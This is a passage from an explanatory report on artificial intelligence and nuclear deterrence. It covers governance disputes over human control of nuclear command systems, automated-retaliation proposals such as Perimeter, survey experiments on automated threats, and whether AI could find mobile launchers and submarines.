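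Their stated reasons had little to do with wanting machines to launch missiles. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a research school in Singapore, reports that France, Britain and the United States objected because the text left out AI's possible benefits for NC3. The text does omit these, and mentions only benefits for disarmament. Russia said the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run their systems.

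The resolution is not legally binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. The 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Earlier drafts had included a passage on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia opposed, but the final draft omitted it, according to IndepthNews. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the deadlock largely to a dispute over Iran, so the passage would probably have failed even if it had stayed in. In early December, 75 countries that have no nuclear weapons and are committed to abolishing them called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, as WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported.

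### What the promises leave open

States have not said which actions count as "critical" to a nuclear decision. Validating a missile warning surely counts. It is less clear whether the word covers a program that removes noise from radar data, ranks targets or summarises diplomatic messages a week before a crisis. Any of these programs could affect the president's decision, but requiring human approval of every step would prohibit automation that militaries have used for decades.

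States also define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues note that the Chinese usage refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American usage includes the wider infrastructure for monitoring, planning and directing forces. China and the United States could therefore sign the same promise about NC3 and apply it to different systems. They might also disagree about what the human has to do, since human "involvement" could mean anything from making the decision to watching a screen.

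Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control. Their officials have said privately that stressing it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Partly because of this objection, the United States left a sentence on nuclear weapons out of the 2023 declaration on military AI when it asked other countries to join.

Verification would be difficult even with perfect definitions. Under the autonomous incidents agreement that CNAS proposed, Belmar could watch how Arden's boats behaved every day. A rival could see almost nothing of how a launch system behaves until a nuclear war, when it would be too late to object to a violation. Inspectors might confirm that an officer sits at a console, but not whether that officer would question the machine in a crisis. States are also unlikely to show rivals the software that controls their nuclear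 weapons, because knowing how it works could help an enemy disable it.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices. Kimball also wants technical talks on "firebreaks", which would automatically block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Domestic auditors with security clearance could find problems that foreign inspectors would never see, but their findings would reassure a rival only if the rival trusted them.

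Su and colleagues suggest starting with a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which no state is thought to operate yet. They think the ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry a nuclear weapon, because a state could otherwise claim that a nuclear-capable drone was conventional. A ban that broad would be harder to evade but less attractive to militaries that want the same drones for conventional war.

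### The argument for a machine that retaliates

Deterrence by retaliation depends on the attacker expecting retaliation, and more missiles cannot ensure that. If Arden has already destroyed Belmar's cities, retaliating will not bring them back and may provoke another attack, so Belmar's leader might decide not to retaliate. The leader might also already be dead. If Arden expects either, Belmar's missiles may not deter it, even if all of them would survive the attack.

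*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the best-known proposal for using AI to ensure retaliation. In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving the United States too little time to respond, and that a first strike might cripple its command system before anyone could order retaliation. They thought the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", so that an attacker could not hope to escape retaliation by striking quickly.

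How much an automated retaliation system would add to deterrence depends on how likely retaliation already is. Suppose Arden values a surprise attack at plus 10 if Belmar does not retaliate and at minus 90 if it does. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If Belmar's leaders have a 50% chance of surviving and, if they survive, an 80% chance of retaliating, the overall chance of retaliation is 40%. Arden is already deterred, and an automated system that raised the chance to 95% would not change its decision.

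Now suppose Belmar's leaders have only a 10% chance of surviving and, if they do, a 50% chance of retaliating. The overall chance of retaliation is 5%, so Arden might attack, and the machine could prevent the war. But the machine could also launch by mistake on any day it was switched on, so Belmar would have to weigh that continuous risk against a benefit that exists only if Arden would otherwise attack.

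The United States resembles the case in which Arden is already deterred, because US submarines could retaliate hours or days after a first strike if someone could still send the order. Backup command posts and clear rules about who replaces a dead president would make it more likely that someone could, with less risk of accidental launch than automated retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz note that very few scholars support automating nuclear use.

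#### Commitment and chance

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal relies on the logic of Herman Kahn's example of a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. A computer programmed to retaliate will do so even if retaliation is pointless or suicidal, unless someone has also programmed it to take that into account.

Thomas Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountain climbers tied together, one of whom wants to force the other to do something. Threatening to jump would not be convincing, because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, the chance that both will fall by accident increases, and the other may give in.

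Automation could make a nuclear threat work in two ways. A perfectly reliable machine would be certain to respond if the enemy crossed the line, like a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel. An unreliable machine might launch even if nobody crossed the line, much as a climber near the edge might slip. That risk could frighten a rival into concessions, but the state that built the machine would face it too.

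Because Arden cannot see the software, Belmar might also claim to have automated its response while keeping a human in charge, hoping to get the benefit without the danger. If Arden suspects a bluff, even a real system will be less effective.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, the closest known equivalent to an automated retaliation system. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the country's leaders. If there was none, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

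Writers disagree about how automatic the system was. Early in their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz present it as an example of one that could launch without further human action, but later they call it semi-automated and treat it as a case of delegation to lower-level commanders. Their account of the bunker supports the later description, because a person still had to take the final step.

The extent of human control depended on how much freedom the official had. If the official could refuse to launch, Perimeter automated only the transfer of authority, but if standing orders required a launch, the official did little more than carry out a step in the system. Even an official with complete freedom would have had little information beyond some sensor readings and a dead communications link. That would hardly count as meaningful control by the standards that states have discussed for conventional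 weapons.

Perimeter was safer in one respect than launching on warning, because it required evidence of an actual explosion. A false alarm like the one in 1983 would not have been enough to trigger it. But its conditions were not fully independent, since the accidental explosion of a single nuclear weapon near Moscow could have set off all the sensors and cut the link to the leadership.

Such a system can also make a crisis calmer. A leader who trusts it has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation will follow even if the warning proves true and the leader dies. A state that kept its system secret would still get this benefit, but the system would not deter rivals who didn't know about it.

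### Testing whether automated threats work

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. Participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support British military action.

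Participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. Some were told that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action. The second group was also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

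The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, about 400 for each kind of explicit threat. Making the threat explicit had a large effect with or without automation. It raised the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not from 35% to 56% and lowered support for using missiles and aircraft from 54% to 45%. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would, and more of them strongly opposed defying the threat (20%, compared with 11%).

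The wording may have exaggerated the effect of automation. Participants read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, but a real system might let Putin cancel the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence about the computer, and the matching one about Putin, for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. In October 2024 they used the softer wording again with 117 British members of parliament, each of whom read both kinds of explicit threat in random order.

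| Study | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, strong wording | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, softer wording | Yes | No statistically significant effect |
| 117 members of parliament, softer wording | No statistically significant effect | Yes, slightly |

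The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it, a negligible difference. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

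These results fit the theory poorly. In the theory, automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable, but the politicians became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. Even in the first public study, belief in the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to defy the threat. Automation may work partly by making a situation seem strange and uncontrollable, in which case the effect could fade as people get used to AI.

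Automated threats also had drawbacks. In the first study, participants thought an accidental Russian launch was over 13 percentage points more likely when a computer was in charge. The politicians saw no significant difference, perhaps because they expected a government to test such a system carefully. Explicit threats of both kinds made the public more hostile to Russia and more willing to spend money on defence, so Russia might gain in the crisis but face a stronger opponent later.

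Ordinary citizens do not decide whether to defy a nuclear threat, although public opinion can limit what a government does. The politicians' responses are better evidence, but few politicians would take part in such a decision either. Participants also knew that the system was real and switched on, which a rival government would struggle to confirm. The threat in the experiments protected an invasion, whereas Lowther and McGiffin wanted a machine that would retaliate for a nuclear attack. The experiments are therefore better evidence about nuclear blackmail than about their proposal.

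### Would a leader ever hand over the decision?

Peter W. Singer thinks the debate about machines launching nuclear weapons is a distraction. In a June 2026 AI Frontiers commentary, he criticised research funders for favouring dangers that resemble film plots. According to his AI Frontiers author page, *Peter W Singer*, no author has more books on the US military's professional reading lists.

Singer argues that political leaders are too sure of themselves to hand AI the most important decision they could ever make. He says they would not even let it choose a Supreme Court judge. He thinks an elected leader who proposed automating nuclear war would soon be out of office, and that autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Singer believes Biden and Xi could easily promise human control because neither would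 ever have considered anything else. He calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic".

He also thinks militaries have little use for AI in launch decisions. They want it for conventional war, where they must find thousands of moving targets and strike them repeatedly. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance.

This argument is good for a living leader with time to think, but weaker for one who expects to be killed, the situation Perimeter was built for. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. This shows that leaders will give up control in advance if they fear that nobody could otherwise retaliate, though not that they would trust a machine with it, since the presidents delegated to people. Singer's "never" covers every future leader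 of nine very different states, and Lowther and McGiffin's article shows that at least some specialists would advise one of them to hand control to a machine.

Singer's claim that the promises are symbolic fits the Biden–Xi statement better than the broader commitments, because the statement covers only the final decision. If the broader commitments had no practical effect, the nuclear-armed states would have had little reason to oppose or abstain on resolution 80/23. France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution overlooked the benefits of AI in NC3, which suggests they want to keep the option of using it there. Rules about using AI for warning and advice could constrain what they plan to do.

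### Losing control without giving it away

Singer also says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may be true, but an adviser can have most of its influence before a leader forms a judgement. Su and colleagues warn that people may come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own thinking, a form of automation bias. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will choose from options written by an algorithm, and that these will leave out the more creative ways to end a crisis.

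Peters, who supports using AI as an adviser, gives an example of how this might happen. He imagines a model that predicts China's response if American conventional weapons destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan. It gives a 68% chance of conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Peters wants commanders to treat this prediction as one input among several, and wants humans to make all the decisions.

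The numbers add up to a 12% chance of nuclear war, but there is no record of similar attacks to show whether the true figure is closer to 2% or 40%. A president might still find "12%" more persuasive than an adviser who said that nobody knew. The model's guess would then have largely determined the decision, even though the president was in the loop and every promise in the table might have been kept. Peters replies that if models can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. That is reasonable, but it depends on showing that they can, which is very hard for events that have never happened.

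Time pressure makes independent judgement harder still. During its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody could review a machine's reasoning in that time. Singer himself warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. He adds that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its early days.

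AI can also add to this pressure without giving advice. A co-author of RAND's 2018 study told the World Economic Forum (2018) that new AI capabilities might make people think they would lose if they hesitated, and that this would make war more likely even with humans "quote-unquote in control".

No public evidence shows that AI has yet weakened a leader's control over nuclear weapons in these ways. The experiments on automation bias involved students, pilots and cadets, and a president would have advisers who could object. But many small decisions to save time or staff could weaken that control even if no leader makes the choice that Singer considers unthinkable, and none of them would look like handing over the launch decision.

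A group of Nobel laureates has called for more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and for a rule that at least two people take part in any such decision, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. More time would help with almost every problem described here. The two-person rule would guard against a reckless or unstable leader, but it might do less against misleading output from a machine, since pairs in the automation experiments made as many errors as people working alone. The second person would be a better check if they had information that had not passed through the same software.

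## Whether AI can find and destroy retaliatory forces

A leader who controls the launch order still cannot retaliate if a first strike has destroyed every weapon. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology is making such a strike easier. Later authors gave AI a larger part in the argument, which now runs roughly as follows:

1. Satellites, drones and other sensors watch more of the world more often, and AI can combine and search their data fast enough to track mobile missiles and submarines.
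2. Weapons are now accurate enough to destroy whatever the sensors find, so a disarming first strike becomes thinkable.
3. The weaker side fears for its second-strike capability, so it disperses its missiles, adopts launch on warning or builds more weapons.

The claim about accuracy has the strongest numerical support. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Lieber and Press on their article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. If failures are independent, two of the older warheads would destroy a silo about 17% of the time, and two of the newer ones 99% of the time. At that rate, an attack on 200 silos with 400 of the newer warheads would leave about two silos standing.

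None of this needs AI, because silos do not move and their positions are easy to learn. AI matters for the forces that survive by hiding. Lieber and Press listed it among several technologies, including missile defence and cyber operations, that add to the effect of more accurate weapons and better sensors. They concluded that hiding could no longer guarantee survival. In April 2018 the American Physical Society (APS) published a letter objecting that Lieber and Press had not compared progress in finding forces with progress in evading detection. For example, sensor networks might become easier to jam and satellites easier to attack.

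### Recognising a mobile launcher

Lieber and Press tested their idea on North Korea, which moves its nuclear missiles by road. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, reports their results. Twenty radar satellites could cover at least 90% of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, or about one every 29 minutes if evenly spaced. Eight radar drones, half of them flying over North Korea, could watch about 97% of the roads continuously.

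The satellites would need radar because ordinary cameras cannot see at night or through cloud. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimated that cameras are usable over land about 30% of the time. Using weather records for 2021, they found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases would all have been visible at once for less than 1% of the year.

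Radar satellites have also become much cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large satellites able to track missile launchers would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5–10 million each. Each surveys about a hundredth as much ground as a large one, so matching the 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones and cost roughly $10–21 billion before launch costs.

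A sensor can detect a launcher without anyone recognising it. The North Korean model assumes that every launcher in view becomes a target, and Loss objects that this leaves out much of the difficulty. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but an official survey later could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked similar on radar and infrared. This is weak evidence of what an attacker could find now, because the coalition had neither today's sensors nor machine learning, but it is stronger evidence that attackers can badly misjudge what they have destroyed.

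AI can sort images much faster than people can, but even a tiny error rate matters when launchers are rare. Fetter and Sankaran note that a program that mistakes only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. If Arden already knows that Belmar's launchers stay in a region with 10,000 other vehicles for each launcher, the same program would produce only one false target for every real one, the same improvement as an error rate a hundred times lower.

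Belmar can also disguise its launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher would look like a common articulated truck and weigh about as much as a loaded one. Even in the sharpest satellite image, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks on Soviet roads. But a disguise that works against cameras may not hide a launcher's radio signals. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that concealment now has to defeat several kinds of sensor at once, which is much harder. It adds that the attacker comes to depend on the networks that combine the sensors' data, and these are vulnerable too.

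Software may also overestimate its accuracy. An experimental US Air Force program was trained to recognise a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. A leader who relied on that figure could start a nuclear war believing that the enemy would have almost no weapons left to retaliate with.

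### The launcher's head start

Even a launcher that Arden has correctly identified can drive away. At 60 km/h, a launcher last seen 30 minutes ago could be anywhere within a 30 km radius, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Halving the delay to 15 minutes halves the radius and cuts the area to a quarter. The table below shows how many warheads Arden would need if each destroyed any launcher within 4 km.

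| Time since last seen | Possible area (sq km) | Warheads to cover the area | Warheads to cover a single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 11,300 | 225 | 15 |
| 30 minutes | 2,800 | 56 | 8 |
| 15 minutes | 700 | 14 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 310 | 6 | 3 |

The circle is an upper limit, because large missiles mostly need roads. North Korea's Hwasong-15, for instance, rides on a nine-axle vehicle that cannot cross much of the country's terrain. The warhead counts for the whole area are slightly too low, because the warheads' blast circles must overlap to cover it. They are still close to Fetter and Sankaran's estimates of several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them.

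AI shortens only part of the delay. Suppose Arden's analysts take 30 minutes to find a launcher in a new image, and a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. By then, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of 9,500 square kilometres. Software that finds the launcher in one minute would reduce that area to 2,100 square kilometres. This is a large gain, but 25 of the remaining 26 minutes are flight time, which faster image analysis cannot shorten.

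Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach nuclear forces deep inside Russia or China. Arden could send a missile new coordinates during its flight, but the United States has chosen not to give its nuclear missiles the ability to receive them, because an enemy might block the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic warheads are released about ten minutes after launch and currently cannot manoeuvre from then on.

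Drones could watch the launchers and strike them within minutes. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks their persistent surveillance could make attacks on launchers more effective. But the drones would first have to get past Belmar's air defences, and Belmar might treat their arrival as the start of an attack. The threat is therefore much greater for a small country with enemy forces nearby, such as North Korea, than for Russia or China.

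### Why submarines are harder to find

Seawater quickly absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies have mainly hunted submarines by sound. Other methods work only at short range. A fast, shallow submarine raises waves that a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look, but one moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable trace on the surface.

A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it from ten times as far away. Conventional magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected submarine from a few hundred metres. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that quantum sensors could extend this to a few kilometres, and perhaps to ten at the theoretical limit. AI could help separate the submarine's signal from natural changes in the magnetic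 field, but those changes are many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest signals quantum sensors can measure.

American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres, about four-fifths of the world's oceans, while staying within range of targets in Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 km covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area would take nearly four million sensors. If there were only 1,000 sensors, each would need a range of about 310 km. Sound can carry that far from a noisy submarine, but modern missile submarines are very quiet.

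Searching the area once a day would take fewer machines. An aerial drone flying at 120 km/h and searching a strip 10 km wide could cover 28,800 square kilometres a day, so Arden would need about 10,000 of them in the air at all times. It would need about 100,000 underwater drones moving at a tenth of that speed. Fetter and Sankaran compare these fleets to all the airliners in flight and all the ships at sea at any moment. Even then, a submarine moving at 5 knots would travel about 220 km between searches.

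Arden could instead place sensors where submarines must pass, such as the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, or the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. It would then have to follow each submarine into the open ocean. The power needed to move through water rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a battery-powered drone that could travel for 16 days at 3 knots would last only two days at 6 knots and six hours at 12. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. The submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

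AI could still reduce the work by predicting where to search. Horowitz notes that an American naval research project, Task Force Ocean, set out to train AI to track better than people. But even if each sensor's range doubled, Arden would still need about a million sensors to watch the whole area.

These figures are for American submarines, which are quiet and carry long-range missiles. Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. AI is a greater threat to a country whose submarines are noisier, carry shorter-range missiles or have only one route to the open ocean, especially if it keeps just one submarine on patrol.

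### Destroying every missile

A disarming strike has to destroy almost everything, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. If Arden attacks 100 targets and has a 95% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
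|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

The size of the arsenal matters as much as the quality of the attacker's AI. With a 99% chance of destroying each missile, Arden would probably destroy all of them if there were ten, but would probably miss at least one if there were 100. This gives a state with few missiles a strong reason to build more. It also explains why Lieber and Press think that cutting nuclear arsenals could be dangerous while the means of destroying them improve.

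The table's figures hold only if each failure is independent, but AI could make failures occur together. Suppose all 100 of Belmar's launchers use the same camouflage, and Arden's software has a 95% chance of being able to detect launchers hidden this way. Arden would then destroy either all of them or none. The chance of destroying any one launcher is still 95% and the average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6% to 95%. Arden also has a 5% chance of facing Belmar's whole arsenal. Belmar could protect itself by varying its camouflage. If it used ten unrelated types, each on ten launchers, Arden's chance of destroying them all would fall to 60%.

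Missile defence could make up for some failures. If Arden destroyed 95% of the missiles on the ground and its defences stopped 80% of the rest, each missile would have a 1% chance of getting through. The chance that none of the 100 got through would be 37%, the same as if Arden had no defences but destroyed 99% of the missiles on the ground.

In peacetime, a 63% chance of losing at least one city would deter almost any leader. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker has to fear a small chance of retaliation. But Loss points out that leaders who believed an enemy attack was imminent might strike first to limit the damage. They would expect five incoming missiles if they struck first and 100 if they waited. AI far too unreliable for a safe disarming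 strike might still make striking first seem less bad than waiting, which is the spiral that Schelling described.

### Deception and the fear of being found

Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 study, argues in his 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, that AI will be at least as useful for deceiving an enemy as for finding one. Karadeniz (2025) reviews the book and explains Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Geist thinks complete awareness of the battlefield is impossible because of basic limits on reasoning under uncertainty. More data would not remove those limits if an enemy had fabricated some of it.

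Fetter and Sankaran give practical support for this view. They think generative AI could create false radio transmissions that are hard to distinguish from real ones, and that deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap. They also describe research on fooling image-recognition software with adversarial examples. An attacker can often create these without access to the program's inner workings, by training a substitute program and finding what fools it. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such attacks. But nobody has found an attack that works against every program, so Belmar could not be sure of fooling Arden's software.

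This is a problem even if Belmar's deception works. Belmar may know that it has sent out 50 decoys, but not whether Arden's software has found a detail that gives them away. Arden has no reason to reveal such a discovery. Deception can therefore protect Belmar's missiles without giving its leaders much confidence that the missiles would survive. The publisher's summary of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* repeats the RAND study's point that AI can upset strategic stability without making forces vulnerable.

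States already prepare for threats that do not yet exist. According to Loss, the United States keeps its silo missiles partly because its submarines might one day become vulnerable. Russia justifies investing in hypersonic and other new weapons as a response to future American missile defences, although today's defences could not stop a large Russian attack. These cases support the prediction that a state would react to AI before AI could disarm it, but neither shows that the reaction would include launch on warning.

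North Korea, for example, could react by keeping warheads mounted on missiles, holding its forces on high alert or letting commanders launch without waiting for an order. Each step would make a disarming strike harder, but accidental or unauthorised use more likely. If it expected to lose its missiles early in a war, it would also have a reason to fire them sooner, and in larger numbers to overwhelm missile defences.

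Missiles are safer once they have dispersed from their bases, but Fetter and Sankaran note that an enemy that sees preparations to disperse may think it has a last chance to strike. Belmar might therefore provoke an attack by sending out its launchers, even if it only meant to protect them.

Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. They acknowledge the risk of an arms race but think one is nearly inevitable, because the sensors and accurate weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also essential in conventional war. That is a good reason to doubt that restraint on nuclear weapons alone would reassure a rival, but a weaker reason to threaten the rival's forces deliberately. If the United States can find most but not all of North Korea's missiles, better weapons could lead to more American deaths than they prevent, by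 increasing the pressure on North Korea to fire early.

Loss adds that if North Korea built more missiles and the United States expanded its ability to find them, China might see a threat to its own forces, even though the American programme was aimed at North Korea.

### Whether far more capable AI could end mutual deterrence

The arguments so far concern AI that analyses data from existing sensors. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could break the system of deterrence that has kept the superpowers from all-out war. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could break it.

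In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are concerned that AI might invent new military technology as well as operate what already exists. The two main fears they report are that superintelligence might locate and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, and that it might design an impenetrable missile defence.

A cyberattack on the command system could have the same effect without the attacker having to find any missiles. If Belmar's submarines, silos and launchers all depend on one network to receive a launch order, an attacker needs to disable only that network instead of 100 separate targets, and the earlier calculation of Belmar's safety no longer applies. In the 1990s the Pentagon found an electronic back door through which intruders might have sent launch orders to American missile submarines. Sending orders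 through a system is a different task from disabling it, but the case shows that nuclear networks can contain serious flaws.

Large cyberattacks so far have been less alarming. Just before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces used, but Ukraine still defended itself effectively. Arden also could not easily test such an attack on Belmar's real command system in peacetime without revealing it. Belmar could limit the danger by giving submarine crews standing orders to retaliate if they lost contact, although this would make an accidental launch more likely.

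In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain why nuclear forces might fail to keep up with advances in AI. Work on the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. AI might find a way to defeat the submarines long before then. To show how AI can speed up research, they give the example of predicting protein structures. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, scientists would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

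This is strong evidence that past rates of progress can be a poor guide, but weaker evidence that AI will find submarines. Generous and colleagues list new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems where solutions are easy to check, which lets AI try a huge number of ideas. Checking may be easy in a simulation, but a navy would also have to test the method in the ocean, against submarines whose crews were trying to hide. A method that works at long range might also be physically impossible.

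They propose preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States once developed but chose not to deploy, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

The political scientist James Fearon makes one of the main objections. As Rendall and colleagues summarise it, countermeasures could defeat attempts to find nuclear forces or block missiles, and even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other critics think spies would soon erase any lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that the first state to build AGI could completely dominate the others.

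Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the question in an article for *Foreign Affairs* and then in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. 80,000 Hours (2026) published the interview as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, with the word "probably" at the end of the title.

#### Which objections have aged

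AI progress has weakened some of the older objections. Fetter and Sankaran cited a 2020 study which found that deep learning's demand for computing power was making further progress unsustainable, but progress has continued in the six years since. In 2019 Loss argued that AI would have too few pictures of missile launchers to learn from, could not work out what a vehicle was for, and could rarely apply what it had learned to a different problem. General-purpose models can now do much of what Loss thought AI could not, so these are poor reasons to expect AI to fail at recognising launchers.

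The objection that an enemy can fool AI has lasted longer. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found extensive evidence that the most advanced systems were vulnerable to manipulation. But this finding too applies to current AI, and the failure of earlier forecasts is a reason not to assume that AI will always be vulnerable.

Objections based on flight time and the size of the ocean do not depend on AI remaining weak. A superintelligent program could not make today's missiles arrive sooner or make a magnetic field weaken less with distance. It might design faster weapons or a new kind of sensor, but somebody would then have to build and deploy them in large numbers, which takes time. A rival might notice 10,000 new drones over the oceans and respond before the drones were ready. Highly automated factories would shorten the delay, so this last objection depends partly on how quickly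 AI changes manufacturing.

An attack would also be hard to test. Arden could rehearse it in simulation millions of times, but Belmar may save its best decoys for a real war, and Arden would get only one attempt. A more capable AI might estimate the chance of success more accurately. A good estimate would include any uncertainty about things Belmar had never revealed, and might discourage an attack.

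A large lead in AI would weaken Geist's argument more, since a state with much weaker AI might create much less convincing fakes. But several of the best ways to hide nuclear forces need no AI. A tunnel hides a launcher from radar, and a quiet submarine makes little noise, however advanced the adversary's software is. The critics' case is therefore strongest for a large state with many kinds of nuclear forces, and weakest for one with a few road-mobile missiles.

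A state might attack before it knows whether its rival's AI could disarm it. Lonergan describes the view of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a great power's progress towards superintelligence could create opportunities for a preventive disarming strike. The three propose a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's attempt to gain a dominant lead. But the two sides would have to agree on how close such a lead was, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. If the two sides disagreed, one might attack the other's computers out of a mistaken fear of being disarmed.

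## How AI in conventional war could lead to nuclear use

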